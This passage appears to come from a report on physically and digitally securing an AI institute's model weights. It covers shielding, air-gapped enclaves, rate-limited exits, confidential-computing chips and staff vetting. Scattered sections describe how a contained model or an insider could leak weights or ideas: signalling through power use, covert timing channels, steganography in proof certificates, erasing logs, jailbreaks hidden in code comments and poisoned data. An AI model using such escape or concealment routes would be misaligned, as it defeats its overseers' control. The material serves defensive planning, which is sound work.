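Copying the institute's terabyte in the five minutes before the guards arrive would take a connection of about 3.3 gigabytes a second, but a thief who is already inside can pull out a drive in moments. One reason to encrypt every drive is that the guards may arrive too late to prevent a theft, even if they are in time to catch the thief at the fence.

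The five-minute response limit also makes staffing expensive. Few private sites can rely on the police to arrive that quickly, so the guards have to be on site. Staffing one post for all 168 hours of the week takes about four and a half full-time people, before allowing for holidays and sickness. Keeping two guards on duty at all times takes at least nine, compared with the institute's total staff of 40. Sharing a guarded campus with other organisations would save most of this cost.

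### Signals that leak from equipment

An attacker may be able to steal information without entering the building. Changing currents in a computer give off faint radio signals, and nearby power cables pick up some of them and carry them outside. TEMPEST is the US government's name for the study of these leaks and the defences against them.

These leaks are most useful for stealing small secrets, such as passwords, keys and the contents of a screen. Suppose that someone inside, or the contained model itself, sends data by making the servers alternately busy and idle, and an accomplice reads one bit a second from the building's electricity use. At that rate, the weights would take about 250,000 years to transmit, but a 300-byte signing key would take 40 minutes.

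A continuous metal skin around the equipment protects against radio leaks. Radio waves drive currents in the metal, and these currents cancel most of the wave on the far side. Any gap lets signals through, so the door needs metal contacts along its edges. Air passes through a honeycomb of narrow metal tubes, which blocks waves longer than roughly twice the width of a tube. Waves at 10 gigahertz are 3 cm long, so each tube has to be less than about 1.5 cm wide to block them.

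For racks that hold protected models, Thiergart and colleagues require shielding that meets specification 94-106 of the US National Security Agency (NSA). Engineers measure shielding in decibels (dB):

attenuation in dB = 10 × log₁₀(power without the shield ÷ power with it)

A reduction of 100 dB cuts a signal's power by a factor of ten billion. In open space, radiated power falls with the square of distance, so the range at which a given receiver can pick up the signal falls by a factor of 100,000. By this rough rule, a signal detectable at up to one kilometre would be detectable only up to one centimetre. The commercial cabinets on Spectrum Control's *EMSEC Cabinets* page offer at least 60 dB, which cuts power by a factor of a million and would reduce the one-kilometre range to one metre.

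The 100 dB requirement in NSA's *Specification for Shielded Enclosures* (1994), which covers 1 kilohertz (kHz) to 10 GHz, applies to the power-supply filters. The enclosure has a separate performance curve. Metal walls are much less effective against low-frequency magnetic fields. ETS-Lindgren's *Shielding Model Series 81 Radio Frequency Shielded Enclosure* (2026), a manufacturer's data sheet, gives 100 dB for magnetic fields at 100 kHz but only 20 dB at 1 kHz, a 100-fold reduction in power. These fields fade quickly with distance, so the weakness matters mainly if an attacker can place a sensor close to the wall.

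The NSA specification also requires engineers to measure around the door frame, the air ducts, the filters and every joint they can reach, and the worst reading counts as the result for the whole enclosure. The shielding must keep its performance for at least five years without major maintenance. In Compliance Magazine's *SCIF and Radio Frequency Secured Facility Design* warns that ordinary SCIF construction won't pass, even with metal foil in the walls. An institute that asks its builder only for "an ICD 705 room" won't get this level of shielding.

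In power conditioning, a filter on the cables lets through the mains current, which alternates 50 times a second, and blocks the much faster signals that carry data. The filter doesn't hide slow changes in power use, such as the busy and idle periods in the example above. To hide those, the institute would have to smooth its demand with batteries or keep the servers equally busy all the time.

### Shielding a rack or a room

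Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether the systems that hold the weights need their own rack, room or building, and whether the racks need to meet the full NSA specification.

Heat and power may determine whether shielded racks are practical for AI servers. ETS-Lindgren (2026) sells a shielded rack that weighs 251 kg empty and has fans and two 16-amp power filters. At 230 volts, the two feeds together supply at most 7.4 kilowatts (kW). Holding the terabyte of weights in the institute's model takes at least 13 of NVIDIA's older H100 chips, which have 80 gigabytes of memory each. In practice that means two servers with eight chips each. At 700 watts per chip, the chips alone draw 11.2 kW, so the institute needs at least two of these racks, both mostly empty. It needs more racks if it wants a spare power feed in each.

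Shielding the whole server room avoids this limit, and the air conditioning can be as large as necessary. But the metal box is larger, with more joints to test, and every technician who enters can reach every machine. A separate building would keep neighbours away from the walls but would need its own guards. The institute's best choice is probably one shielded room, with enough space and a strong enough floor to add shielded racks if the institute later moves to SL5.

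### Power and cooling from outside

The Department of Defense places utilities outside the secure area wherever possible, so that maintenance workers don't need to enter. But this leaves equipment the servers depend on in a less protected part of the building. A saboteur can stop all work by switching off the chillers, without entering the secure area.

Sites usually guard against breakdowns with spare equipment, which works well. If the servers need two generators, the site has three, and critical sites also have two electricity supplies that follow separate routes. Spares don't protect against an attacker if one control computer can switch off all three generators, or if both supplies enter through the same unlocked plant room. The controls therefore need their own isolated network, and the plant rooms need locks and alarms.

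Shared systems are worse, because another tenant or the landlord's contractor may have access to them. The SL5 draft lists isolating shared power, cooling and fire suppression between Red Zones as an unsolved problem. A rented floor cooled by the landlord's chillers would be a poor place for the institute to keep the only copy of anything that has to keep running.

### Which parts of ICD 705 to use

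ICD 705 was never meant to be a fixed list. AFCEA, a US association for defence communications, quotes its instruction to assess the threats, vulnerabilities and assets at each site, and then to relax or exceed particular standards as needed. Thiergart and colleagues let the choice depend on whether a site fears only the theft of weights and keys, or also sabotage, escape by the model and the theft of ideas. A reasonable division looks like this:

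| Measure | Theft of weights and keys | Theft of ideas | Sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vestibules, strong walls and alarms | Essential | Essential | Essential |
| Shielding and power filters | Around the servers | Around screens as well | Little use |
| Soundproofing and no windows | Little use in the server room | Essential in offices | Little use |
| Protected plant rooms and spare cooling | Little use | Little use | Essential |

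The rooms where people edit and approve the world-models and the checker need the same walls and alarms as the server room, because the institute worries about someone altering those files as well as stealing the weights. If theft of the weights were the only concern, it could put a small server room behind strong walls and leave its offices fairly ordinary. Soundproofing can stay at Group 3, except in meeting rooms with loudspeakers. Preventing a model from escaping depends mostly on network security, although the ban on wireless parts and the shielding both help.

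### New building, conversion or rented space

A new building gives the most control over layout, but it is the slowest option unless the site already has power and planning permission. Converting an existing building is often no cheaper. *Leasing SCIF Space* (Stolley, Griffin and Gilmore, 2025) warns that retrofitting can cost more than rebuilding, because the shielding has to be built into the walls, ceilings and doors. Occupants also have to move out during the work. If they rent, they may need the landlord's consent for each change and may have to restore the space when they leave.

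Renting an existing secure room would be quickest, and Volkov and colleagues suggest sharing SCIFs that universities already have. A shared room could suit the institute's researchers better than its servers. Nevo argues in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that no existing facility can both make full use of frontier AI and defend it against the most capable states. Nevo recommends starting with small prototype sites that run models but don't train them from scratch, which is close to what the institute needs.

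Cushman & Wakefield's *ICD 705 POA&M Rescission* estimates that planning, building and accrediting secure rooms takes 12 to 24 months or longer. Stolley and colleagues estimate 12 to 18 months for accreditation alone. Even 18 months in total would be a serious problem for a two-year grant. If the institute spent its £21.6 million at an even rate, £16.2 million would be gone before anyone could use the rooms. It would have to build before hiring most of its staff, or begin in rented rooms with a less dangerous model.

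Costs are harder to estimate. Nevo expects full-scale SL5 data centres to need tens of billions of dollars, but those are sites for training frontier models. If the institute built 300 square metres of Red Zone at an invented price of £10,000 per square metre, including shielding for the server room, it would spend £3 million, or 14% of the budget, excluding computers and guards. At twice that price, the building would cost more than half a year's total spending.

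The standard may also change during construction. A January 2025 memorandum required all US SCIFs to meet ICD 705 by the end of 2028 (Security Industry Association, 2026). In May 2026 a new memorandum withdrew the requirement for compliance plans, but Cushman & Wakefield expect a stricter version that will also affect existing sites. Spare space inside the walls and around the ducts would let the institute add shielding without demolition.

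Some parts need to be ordered long before construction begins. Stolley and colleagues expect delays for vault doors, special seals and foil barriers. The AI chips may take longest, because the security features that SL5 requires take years to develop. Thiergart and colleagues want buyers to negotiate with manufacturers while the chips are still being designed. A customer that needs sixteen chips lacks the influence to do this, so the institute should find out which chips its model supplier plans to use, and size the server room's power and cooling for those.

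## Isolating the network and securing the computers

The shielded server room still has to exchange data with the outside. Grid operators send measurements, engineers install new software, and finished controllers go to the control rooms that will use them. Any of these transfers could carry harmful data in or valuable data out.

The SL5 draft contains a detailed public design for controlling the network and computers. The example institute has chosen SL4 but should still copy much of this design, because a slow link and a well-divided network cost little compared with walls and guards. The chips are the difficult part, and the institute can postpone some of their security features until it moves to SL5.

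### Screening what comes in

Thiergart and colleagues want all outside data to arrive first in a staging area, on machines physically separate from the internal network. Software there scans it for hostile content. Data that passes may move to the internal network. The rest stays in quarantine until a person clears or rejects it. The rule covers everything an AI model might read, including images, audio and configuration files.

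Some hostile content is ordinary malware, and some targets AI models. Poisoned training data can plant a backdoor, so that a model behaves normally until a particular trigger appears in its input. A jailbreak is text that gets a model to ignore its restrictions. An attacker could hide one in a comment in a software library, and the AI model that reviews the institute's code might then approve something it should have rejected.

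Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can yet detect such content reliably. An attacker can build a similar detector and rewrite the text until it passes. A poisoned example may also look normal on its own.

Human review offers limited protection. Suppose the institute imports a million documents, 100 of them poisoned, and its detector catches 90% of the poisoned ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would flag about 10,100 documents, and at two minutes each, one person would need nine weeks to read them. The ten poisoned documents that the detector missed would enter the network without human review, because the draft requires it only for quarantined data. If someone also read a random thousand of the documents that passed, the chance of finding any of the ten would be about 1%.

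Defences therefore have to keep changing. NIST (2026) published a mathematical proof supporting continuous monitoring and updating, which extends the logic of Gödel's incompleteness theorems to AI. Thiergart and colleagues want sites to record which version of the detector screened each file, so that staff can rescan old data when a better detector arrives. Updates are slower on an isolated network because someone has to carry each one in.

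The institute's best protection is to import very little. It doesn't train a frontier model, so it doesn't need billions of web pages. A year of frequency readings from a power grid, for example, is a column of numbers, and the staging area can reject any file that contains anything else. This keeps out hidden instructions, although an attacker could still falsify the readings.

The largest import is the contained model. The institute can compare a cryptographic fingerprint of the model's files with one from the supplier to check whether anyone changed them in transit. This check can't detect a backdoor that was already there when the model left the supplier. The institute has to rely on the proof checker and strict limits on what the model can reach to protect against such a backdoor.

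### The internal network and the weight enclave

The air-gapped internal network contains a smaller, stricter network called the weight enclave, which includes only the computers that need direct access to the weights. These computers run the model, train it further or study its inner workings. Staff terminals and less dangerous models stay outside the enclave and communicate with it through a controlled link.

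This is a big change for some laboratories. *Security*, a talk published by FAR.AI on data centres and model weights, mentions that weights are sometimes still stored on researchers' laptops.

The institute must test, approve and sign every program before it can run inside the enclave. A digital signature is a number that depends on both the program and a secret key. If anyone changes even one character, the signature no longer matches and the chip will not run the program. The draft also bans interactive coding in the enclave. Researchers used to changing one line and rerunning a program twenty times a day would have to submit each version for approval, which could easily limit them to one run a day.

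Even if each program is signed separately, an attacker who controls the order in which programs run could combine them to send out the weights. For example, one approved program might copy a block of memory and another might send a block of memory to the exit, both of which are harmless in normal use. Thiergart and colleagues call this a composition attack and note that current AI chips have no mechanism to prevent it. A chip could accept only approved sequences of operations, as in Ascend-CC, a research design from 2024. Alternatively, engineers could merge the steps into one larger program and verify that it leaks nothing. This doesn't require the chipmaker's help, but it makes the software harder to write.

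Most research can avoid the enclave's restrictions by running elsewhere. Suppose the contained model writes a program that simulates the battery under a million different disturbances. The program leaves the enclave and runs on a confined machine with few privileges in the wider internal network, and the results go back to the model. Nobody has reviewed the code, but it can't steal the weights because they aren't on that machine. Controllers, which are tiny compared with the model that designs them, can be trained the same way.

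### How slow the exit should be

The weights' size is their one natural defence. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, by the think tank IAPS with input from 21 experts in cyber and hardware security, calls the weights uniquely defensible because nobody can memorise a terabyte or pass it on in conversation.

Thiergart and colleagues use this by limiting the rate at which data can leave the enclave. The limit is part of the hardware, so it still works if the monitoring software fails and nobody notices the theft. A simple version would be a serial link whose components can't run any faster. The right limit follows from a short formula:

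highest safe rate = size of the model in bits ÷ shortest acceptable theft time

The institute wants the theft of a terabyte to take at least two years, the length of its grant. A terabyte is 8 trillion bits and two years is about 63 million seconds, so the limit would be about 127 kilobits per second (kbit/s).

But this assumes that the thief copies the weights unchanged. Rounding each weight from 16 bits to 4 shrinks the file to 250 gigabytes, and the rounded model usually works nearly as well. To keep the theft time at two years, the institute has to cut the limit to a quarter, about 32 kbit/s.

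| What leaves | 10 Gbit/s | 1 Mbit/s | 100 kbit/s | 32 kbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights, 1 TB | 13 minutes | 93 days | 2.5 years | 8 years |
| Weights rounded to 4 bits, 250 GB | 3 minutes | 23 days | 8 months | 2 years |
| A large set of the model's answers, 10 GB | 8 seconds | 22 hours | 9 days | 29 days |
| A long proof certificate, 60 MB | 0.05 seconds | 8 minutes | 80 minutes | 4 hours |
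| A written account of an idea, 100 kB | Under a millisecond | 0.8 seconds | 8 seconds | 25 seconds |

These times assume that the thief uses the whole link day and night, which would stop the institute's own work, and someone would surely ask why. To avoid attention, a thief could use only half the capacity, but would then need four years to copy the rounded weights. A second exit of the same speed would halve the time, so the limit has to apply to all exits combined.

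A limit of 32 kbit/s allows about 346 megabytes a day, or nearly 60 million words of plain text, which is more than forty people can read. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that the approach works only if the model is much larger than the outputs that need to cross the boundary, and they leave the choice of rate open. They also suggest ways to send less, such as summarising results inside the enclave or having the model send out a plan for an experiment that less capable models then carry out.

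The limit applies between the enclave and the rest of the internal network. To leave the site, a file also has to cross the air gap on something a person carries, and a terabyte drive in a pocket would defeat any limit on the link. The institute could restrict its releases to 700-megabyte discs, since the full model would fill more than 1,400 of them.

### Copying a model through its answers

A thief who can't get the weights may be able to train an imitation on the model's answers, a method called distillation. If this takes a million worked answers of 10 kilobytes each, the thief needs 10 gigabytes, which can pass through the 32 kbit/s exit in a month. The copy would probably be weaker than the original, but it might be good enough for the thief.

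Limiting what the model's answers contain would do more to prevent imitation than slowing the link, which the institute built to let those answers out. Models usually write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, and Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing these to save capacity. Removing them should also make imitation harder, since an imitator can learn more from the reasoning than from the answer alone.

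The air gap also keeps outsiders from collecting the model's answers and using them to rebuild it, which customers of a company that sells access to a chatbot could try to do. The answers go only to the institute's 40 staff, and customers receive only controllers and certificates. A battery controller, for example, contains too little information for anyone to rebuild a frontier model from it. An insider could still collect answers on the internal network, so the institute should log how much each person asks for.

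No practical limit protects ideas, so the institute has to rely on compartments for those.

### Why certificates suit a narrow exit

Finding a proof may produce terabytes of failed attempts, but only the successful proof needs to leave the enclave. For the battery, that proof is a few lines of arithmetic.

Certificates for real software are much longer. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) describes how the company's model Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The proofs total 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source Libraries*, 2026), or about 1.5 million per library. At an assumed 40 bytes a line, an average certificate would be about 60 megabytes and take four hours to send out at 32 kbit/s, and the whole collection would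 take three weeks.

Some proofs are shorter. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) mentions a 91,000-line verified library on the gaps between prime numbers. On the same assumption, it would take 15 minutes to send out. A narrow exit can handle both kinds of proof, since even the 60-megabyte certificate is about four thousand times smaller than the rounded weights. But an institute that wanted to verify hundreds of large programs would need a faster exit, and would have to accept that the weights could be stolen in less time.

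A model could also hide a secret message in a long certificate. Renaming a proof's variables or reordering some of its steps leaves it valid, so the model could encode the message in those choices and the checker would still accept the proof. Hiding one message inside another is called steganography. With one free choice per line, a proof of 1.5 million lines could hide about 180 kilobytes, which is more than enough for the idea in the table.

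The institute can remove much of this space by rewriting every certificate in a standard form before release, with fixed names and a fixed order of steps. It could also ask the model for the shortest proof it can find. Each method reduces how much hidden information a single release can carry, but neither eliminates it, because a model can still choose between two quite different proofs.

### Leaks that avoid the main exit

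IAPS lists three routes by which weights can leave a data centre: the main network, the servers' management network, and covert channels. If the main network's outside connection is slow but the management network has its own fast one, a thief will use the management network. The institute should keep both networks behind the same air gap and count both towards the limit.

Covert channels carry information through means not designed for communication. For example, a compromised server could send harmless packets and encode data in the delays between them, with a short delay for 0 and a long one for 1. At 1,000 packets a second, it would leak 1 kbit/s. Leaking the rounded weights at that rate would take 63 years, but leaking the 100-kilobyte idea would take 13 minutes.

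*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) specifies a gateway device that removes timing signals and data hidden in packet headers. It is meant for clusters whose owner and outside inspector don't trust each other, so it avoids any processor that both would have to trust. The institute could use a simpler device, such as one that sends packets at a fixed interval and writes a new header for each.

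Signals can also bypass the cables. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* proposes cheap enclosures, sensors, jamming and surprise inspections of the hardware, and estimates that the materials, excluding other expenses, would come to less than 1% of the cluster's cost. A site like the institute's, which already has a shielded room, would need fewer additions.

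### One-way links and fixed software

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes a stricter design for sites with a narrower purpose. They would do only inference, which means running a trained model to get answers. The sites would operate at SL5 behind data diodes, which are links whose hardware can carry data in only one direction. A common type has a light source at one end of an optical fibre and a light sensor at the other, so nothing can be sent back.

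A site that answers questions needs at least one link in each direction. If each link is one-way, an attacker can't use the outgoing link to send commands in, or the incoming link to take data out. The outgoing link also needs a rate limit, because an attacker could send the whole model out through a 10 Gbit/s diode in 13 minutes.

RAND's design strictly divides the site into parts and uses formally verified protocols for the traffic between them. A protocol is a set of rules for exchanging messages. Verification can prove, for example, that no sequence of messages can make the inner side send anything except an answer. The components have as few features as possible, so there is less to verify.

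| | RAND's inference data centre | Thiergart and colleagues' SL5 design |
|---|---|---|
| Work with the weights | Running a trained model | Training, adjusting, running and studying models |
| Boundary | One-way links and verified protocols | Hardware limit on outgoing data |
| Software | Fixed | Changes after testing and signing |
| Readiness | Buildable now from proven technology, according to RAND | Partly depends on chips that don't yet meet the requirements |

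Thiergart and colleagues' design is for research, which constantly needs new code and new models. RAND's design is for using a finished model, and RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. RAND accepts that the fixed software and limited connections make it unsuitable for most other uses. The design is buildable now but can't yet be ordered as a product, and RAND wants organisations to begin detailed design and prototypes.

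The institute falls between the two. A supplier provides its contained model already trained, and the research that changes daily, such as new world-models and better proof tools, doesn't need direct access to the weights. The institute could therefore run the model on fixed software behind one-way links, as RAND proposes, and do everything else on the wider internal network. When the checker rejects a proof, the institute can include the counterexample in its next question to the model, without changing the weights. It would need the more flexible enclave only if it wanted to train the contained model further or study its inner workings.

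### Chips that keep secrets from their own servers

AI chips sit inside a host, an ordinary server whose processor loads their programs and passes them data. On a conventional machine, whoever controls the host can read the weights from the chips' memory. Confidential computing is a set of hardware features that prevent this. Much of it depends on a root of trust, a small protected part of the chip that contains a secret key from the factory.

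The root of trust makes attestation possible, which is a cryptographic proof by a machine of its identity and the software it has started. At the institute, this would happen each time the servers start:

1. The chip checks the maker's signature on its firmware, the built-in software that controls it, and records a fingerprint of each program it loads.
2. It signs the record with its secret key.
3. A key server compares the signature with the chipmaker's records and the fingerprints with a list of approved software.
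4. If everything matches, the key server releases the key that decrypts the weights.

NVIDIA, which makes most of the chips that support this, has published a design in which the supplier delivers the model fully encrypted and keeps control of the weights even on a customer's premises. This would suit the institute's supplier well, because even the institute's administrators couldn't copy the model. The air gap complicates the design slightly, because the chips can't contact the supplier over the internet. The supplier would have to install its own key server in the Red Zone.

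Once the weights are decrypted, the chip has to prevent the host from reading them. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* describes a protected region of the chip's memory that hardware firewalls block the host's operating system and administrators from accessing. The host's processor also has a protected area, which encrypts the weights before they move to the chip.

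The same features can protect customers. In a paper with Irregular, Anthropic describes how to run a model so that nobody can read users' questions or the model's answers outside the protected hardware. A grid operator might want this protection when it sends the institute details of the grid's weak points.

*Encrypted chip links* protect the data that constantly passes between the chips that share a model. VentureBeat reports that the links in NVIDIA's Rubin generation carry 3.6 terabytes a second per chip, twice as much as those in the earlier Blackwell. At that speed, the institute's whole model could cross a link in under a third of a second, so a tap there would be very valuable to an attacker, and the encryption has to be part of the hardware.

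*Tamper protection* covers data during computation, when it has to be unencrypted. Sensors detect attempts to open or probe the chip, and the chip can then erase its secrets.

Chips on the market do not meet this standard. Thiergart and colleagues point out that Blackwell's memory protection and code checks depend on the host's processor, whereas they want the AI chip to enforce its own rules even if the host is completely compromised. Manufacturers also exclude physical attacks from their guarantees. NVIDIA's guarantee does not cover a technician with a probe, for example, so facilities have to rely on walls, guards and staff vetting to stop such attacks.

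Support for confidential computing also varies between chip makers. The blogger elsiejang1 noted in *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* that Google's AI chips (TPUs) didn't yet offer it, and that weights are only as secure as the least secure chip that runs them. The institute should check whether its supplier's hardware supports confidential computing before agreeing to match it.

OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* describes a pilot with staff from AISI and Anthropic on NVIDIA's H100 chips. The pilot aimed to test a model on biology questions without revealing the model to the evaluators or the questions to the developer. It worked on a small scale in a rented cloud, with an open model standing in for Anthropic's own. This falls short of protecting a frontier model against a state.

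Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, doubts whether the security assumptions behind this kind of hardware are acceptable when it has to replace trust between people. The institute can be less demanding because the hardware is only one of its layers of security. If attestation fails, a thief still has to get past the rate limit and the air gap.

### Suppliers, encryptors and cables

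All these features depend on the chipmaker. Someone who alters a chip during manufacture can install a backdoor that bypasses every other defence. Firmware is an easier target, since attackers can change it after the chip leaves the factory. *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (Garland, 2026) reports a demonstration by NVIDIA and the security company Eclypsium that compromising the underlying machines could affect a model and its reasoning without the usual security tools detecting it. Eclypsium sells protection against such attacks, so it has an interest in the result.

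Thiergart and colleagues want each site to keep a list of its suppliers and what they provide, assess them regularly, and pass its security requirements down to their subcontractors. Before accepting AI chips, the site tests a sample to check whether the host can read the protected memory, whether the chip produces valid attestations, and whether it rejects unsigned firmware. A buyer of sixteen chips can test all of them in a few days.

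Staff also inspect critical parts with X-rays and electrical tests, before first use and periodically afterwards. These inspections should catch counterfeit parts or an extra component on a circuit board, but probably not a change to a few of the tens of billions of transistors on an AI chip. Buying from several makers reduces the damage one dishonest supplier can do, but a model written for one maker's chips may not run well on another's.

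Using two suppliers is much easier for network encryptors, the boxes that scramble traffic between buildings. Under the NSA's "Rule of Two", traffic passes through two encryptors from different manufacturers, one after the other. If each has a 5% chance of containing a flaw that the attacker can exploit, and the flaws are independent, the chance that both do is 0.25%. Two boxes of the same model would probably share any flaw. But a failure in either box cuts the connection, so the site needs spares.

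Thiergart and colleagues don't fully trust this arrangement. They question whether anyone can secure long-distance links against the most capable states, and they ban direct network connections between weight enclaves at different sites. Any transfer too large for the capped exit must go by encrypted drive.

Where enclave traffic leaves the Red Zone, the draft also requires a protected distribution system: cables in hardened pipes with alarms. Ordinary SCIF rules require this only for unencrypted traffic, but the draft applies it to encrypted traffic too. The institute can avoid the expense of both encryptors and pipes by keeping the enclave, the checker and the researchers' terminals in one Red Zone. This is a good reason to use a single building rather than add a second office in London to spare staff the commute.

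### Proving that the infrastructure works

The rate limit, the key server and the logs all depend on software or firmware that may have flaws. Formal verification, the institute's specialty, can help here too. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) proposes verified network equipment that guarantees a machine or an AI agent can't upload more than a set amount of data. It also suggests verified logging systems that would guarantee records are complete and unaltered, since intruders usually try to erase their traces and a contained model with enough access might do the same.

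Verified systems have existed for decades. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* lists landmarks such as the seL4 operating system kernel and the CompCert compiler, which expert teams built over several years. The paper then describes how one person with consumer AI subscriptions developed a full stack in five weeks, from the application down to a chip design ready for manufacture, with each layer verified to a stated degree. Anthropic's work on 123 libraries also suggests that AI makes verification easier, and it found bugs that had gone undetected for years. Such proofs should be practical for an institute with its own powerful model.

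ARIA now funds some of this work. Its 2026 call under the Safeguarded AI programme is for teams to build security-critical components with machine-checked proofs. ARIA argues that "speed from AI does not require trust in AI" because the checker catches any mistakes (quoted in *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back*, 2026). One funded project, Keystone, involves researchers at Imperial College London and EPFL in Switzerland who want to build verified software for serving language models. This software takes users' requests and runs them on shared chips, so a flaw could reveal one user's data to another or let an attacker shut the service down.

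Keystone has only recently begun, so the institute can't plan around its results. It could start with its own capped exit. The controlling program can be very short, and engineers would only need to prove that the number of bits sent in any period never exceeds the limit. The proof would assume that the clock is correct, so engineers should seal the clock inside the device and test the link's actual speed from time to time.

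## Vetting staff and controlling access

Walls and network limits don't stop someone who has a valid pass and a good reason to be inside. An administrator who can load the weights onto a server may also be able to copy them to a drive. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* describes how a state's spies could recruit agents at every level of an AI project while its hackers attack the network. The institute has to vet the people it hires and arrange the work so that one bad choice isn't enough to lose the weights.

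### Five levels of sensitivity

The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues would assign each post, rather than each person, one of five Sensitivity Levels (SenL-1 to SenL-5) based on the post's access to protected models and security-critical systems. SenL-1 covers ordinary company access, and SenL-5 is for custodians, the few people who handle the weights themselves. A companion document, the SenL Framework, defines the levels in between. The table shows one way to divide the institute's 40 posts and lists the duties the draft introduces at each level.

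| Level | Posts at the institute | Duties |
|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 | 8: reception, finance, administration | Confidentiality agreement; consent to monitoring |
| SenL-2 | 6: office IT, customer support | Same as SenL-1 |
| SenL-3 | 14: engineers who write world-models and proof tools | Report foreign contacts; limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | 8: staff who run the contained model or approve changes to the checker and world-models | Give notice of travel; accept the two-person rule |
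| SenL-5 | 4: custodians of the weights and signing keys | Special handling procedures; limits on later jobs |

Each level keeps the duties of the levels below it. The UK government (2024) builds up its security controls for classified information in the same way.

Everyone fills in a background disclosure form, which the draft calls a "Private SF-86", named after the questionnaire for US government security clearances. The government form includes questions about past jobs, relatives abroad, debts and criminal convictions. The employer checks the answers against whatever sources it can lawfully use. At SenL-4 and SenL-5, it also interviews the applicant and people who know them.

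Staff are rescreened every 18 months at SenL-1 and every 13 months at SenL-5, as well as when they move to a more sensitive post or when monitoring turns up a warning sign. The levels differ more in monitoring, which ranges from occasional criminal-record checks to close observation of everything custodians do on restricted systems.

Grading posts mainly by access to models could leave a gap at the institute. An engineer who edits the battery's world-model may never access the weights, but could make the certificate worthless by deleting a zero. The people who approve such edits are therefore at SenL-4 in the table.

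### Moving the weights

Suppose one of the institute's two AI servers fails and an engineer needs to load the weights onto its replacement. The draft requires two people to authorise any operation on the weights, at least one of them a custodian. Hardware or software has to enforce this, so two signatures on a form aren't enough. The institute's procedure could look like this:

1. The engineer files a request that names the file, the machines, the reason and the time. The engineer can't approve it.
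2. A custodian and the security officer separately compare the request with the fault report, and each approves it.
3. They enter the server room together and insert their smart cards. Each card holds a share of the key that unlocks the weights.
4. The new server proves by attestation that it is running approved software, and the system copies the weights to it in encrypted form.
5. The two compare the copy's cryptographic fingerprint with the original's. They then remove the failed server's drives and shred them.
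6. The system records the names, times, fingerprint and drive serial numbers in a log that neither of them can edit. The next morning, someone who took no part compares the log with the request.

For the third step, suppose the key is the number 7. The institute picks a line that crosses the vertical axis at 7, such as y = 7 + 3x, and puts a different point from the line on each card, starting with (1, 10), (2, 13) and (3, 16). Any two points determine the line, and therefore the key. A single point doesn't help, because lines through it cross the axis at every possible value. (Real systems use very large whole numbers that wrap around at a fixed limit.) If the four custodians and the security officer have one card each, every pair includes at least one custodian's card, and losing one card doesn't lock everybody out.

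A spy who has recruited one custodian will look for a second, so the chance that both approvers are traitors is higher than it would be if they were independent. If one employee in a hundred would betray the institute, the chance for two independent approvers would be one in 10,000. NIST's guidance, which the draft reproduces, suggests rotating duties to make collusion harder. Rotation stops a pair from getting too comfortable, but it doesn't help much against two people whom a state has already recruited. Four custodians make six possible pairs, so those two would still be on duty together about one shift in six.

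Both approvers should be human, because the rule is partly there to guard against the contained model. In an emergency, anyone on duty should be able to disconnect the enclave alone, but restarting it should take two people.

### Escorts and night shifts

Under the SL5 draft, only SenL-5 staff may enter a Red Zone unescorted, and two authorised people must be present at all times. Everyone else, including SenL-4 staff and visiting technicians, needs a SenL-5 escort throughout, and the site logs what they do.

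Once holidays and sickness are included, keeping a pair on duty around the clock takes more than the nine people estimated for the guards. Each post must be staffed for 8,760 hours a year. Someone who works 37.5 hours a week, takes the 5.6 weeks of holiday required by British law and is ill for one week works about 1,700 hours. One post therefore takes about five people and a constant pair about ten, which is a quarter of the institute's staff.

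The institute can avoid most of this by leaving the server room locked and empty at night, with alarms on and guards outside. Staffing a pair for 50 hours a week takes only about three people, so four custodians are enough. But a server that fails at 2 a.m. stays broken until morning.

The escort rule is harder to follow. The 22 people at SenL-3 and SenL-4 all have desks in the Red Zone, so each custodian would have to watch five or six colleagues all day. A site at SL5 would in practice have to vet all 22 to SenL-5, which would put 26 of the 40 staff at the top level. At SL4, the institute can apply the rule only to the server room and let vetted researchers work unescorted in their offices.

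### Insiders who ended up in court

Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in May 2019, and his job gave him legitimate access to confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centres. According to the Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024), he uploaded more than 500 of these files to a personal account between May 2022 and May 2023. Prosecutors also say he did not tell Google that a Chinese start-up had offered him a job as chief technology officer during this period, at about $14,800 a month, or that he later founded his own company in Shanghai.

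Google already had many of the usual controls, and the indictment shows how Ding got past them. The last column lists measures that would probably have stopped or exposed him.

| What Ding did | What Google had in place | What the institute would need |
|---|---|---|
| Pasted text into a notes app, saved it as PDFs and uploaded them | Logs and monitoring of data transfers | Work computers with no route to the internet |
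| Took on roles at two start-ups | A contract that banned competing work | A search of company records and public sources at each rescreening |
| Spent five months in China | An instruction to report work from abroad | Travel notices that someone compares with attendance |
| Had a colleague scan his badge while he was away | Badge readers and cameras | A fingerprint check as well as a card |
| Said he had deleted the files from a later upload | An interview and a signed statement | Immediate suspension and a search of all earlier uploads |

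The Los Angeles Times' *Ex-Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets* (2024) gives the clearest account of the borrowed badge, which investigators discovered from surveillance footage only after Ding had resigned. The mistake in the last row may have been the most damaging. Google questioned Ding on 8 December 2023 but didn't discover the earlier uploads until about 29 December. Between those dates, he booked a one-way ticket to Beijing and, according to the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*, downloaded the stolen files to his own computer.

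Vetting Ding when he was hired would have found nothing, because the thefts began three years later. Rescreening might have worked, but only with lucky timing. Checks every 18 months from his first day would have put one eight days before the first upload and the next in November 2023, long after most of the damage was done. A 13-month cycle would have put one in August 2022, about two months after he began discussing the job in China.

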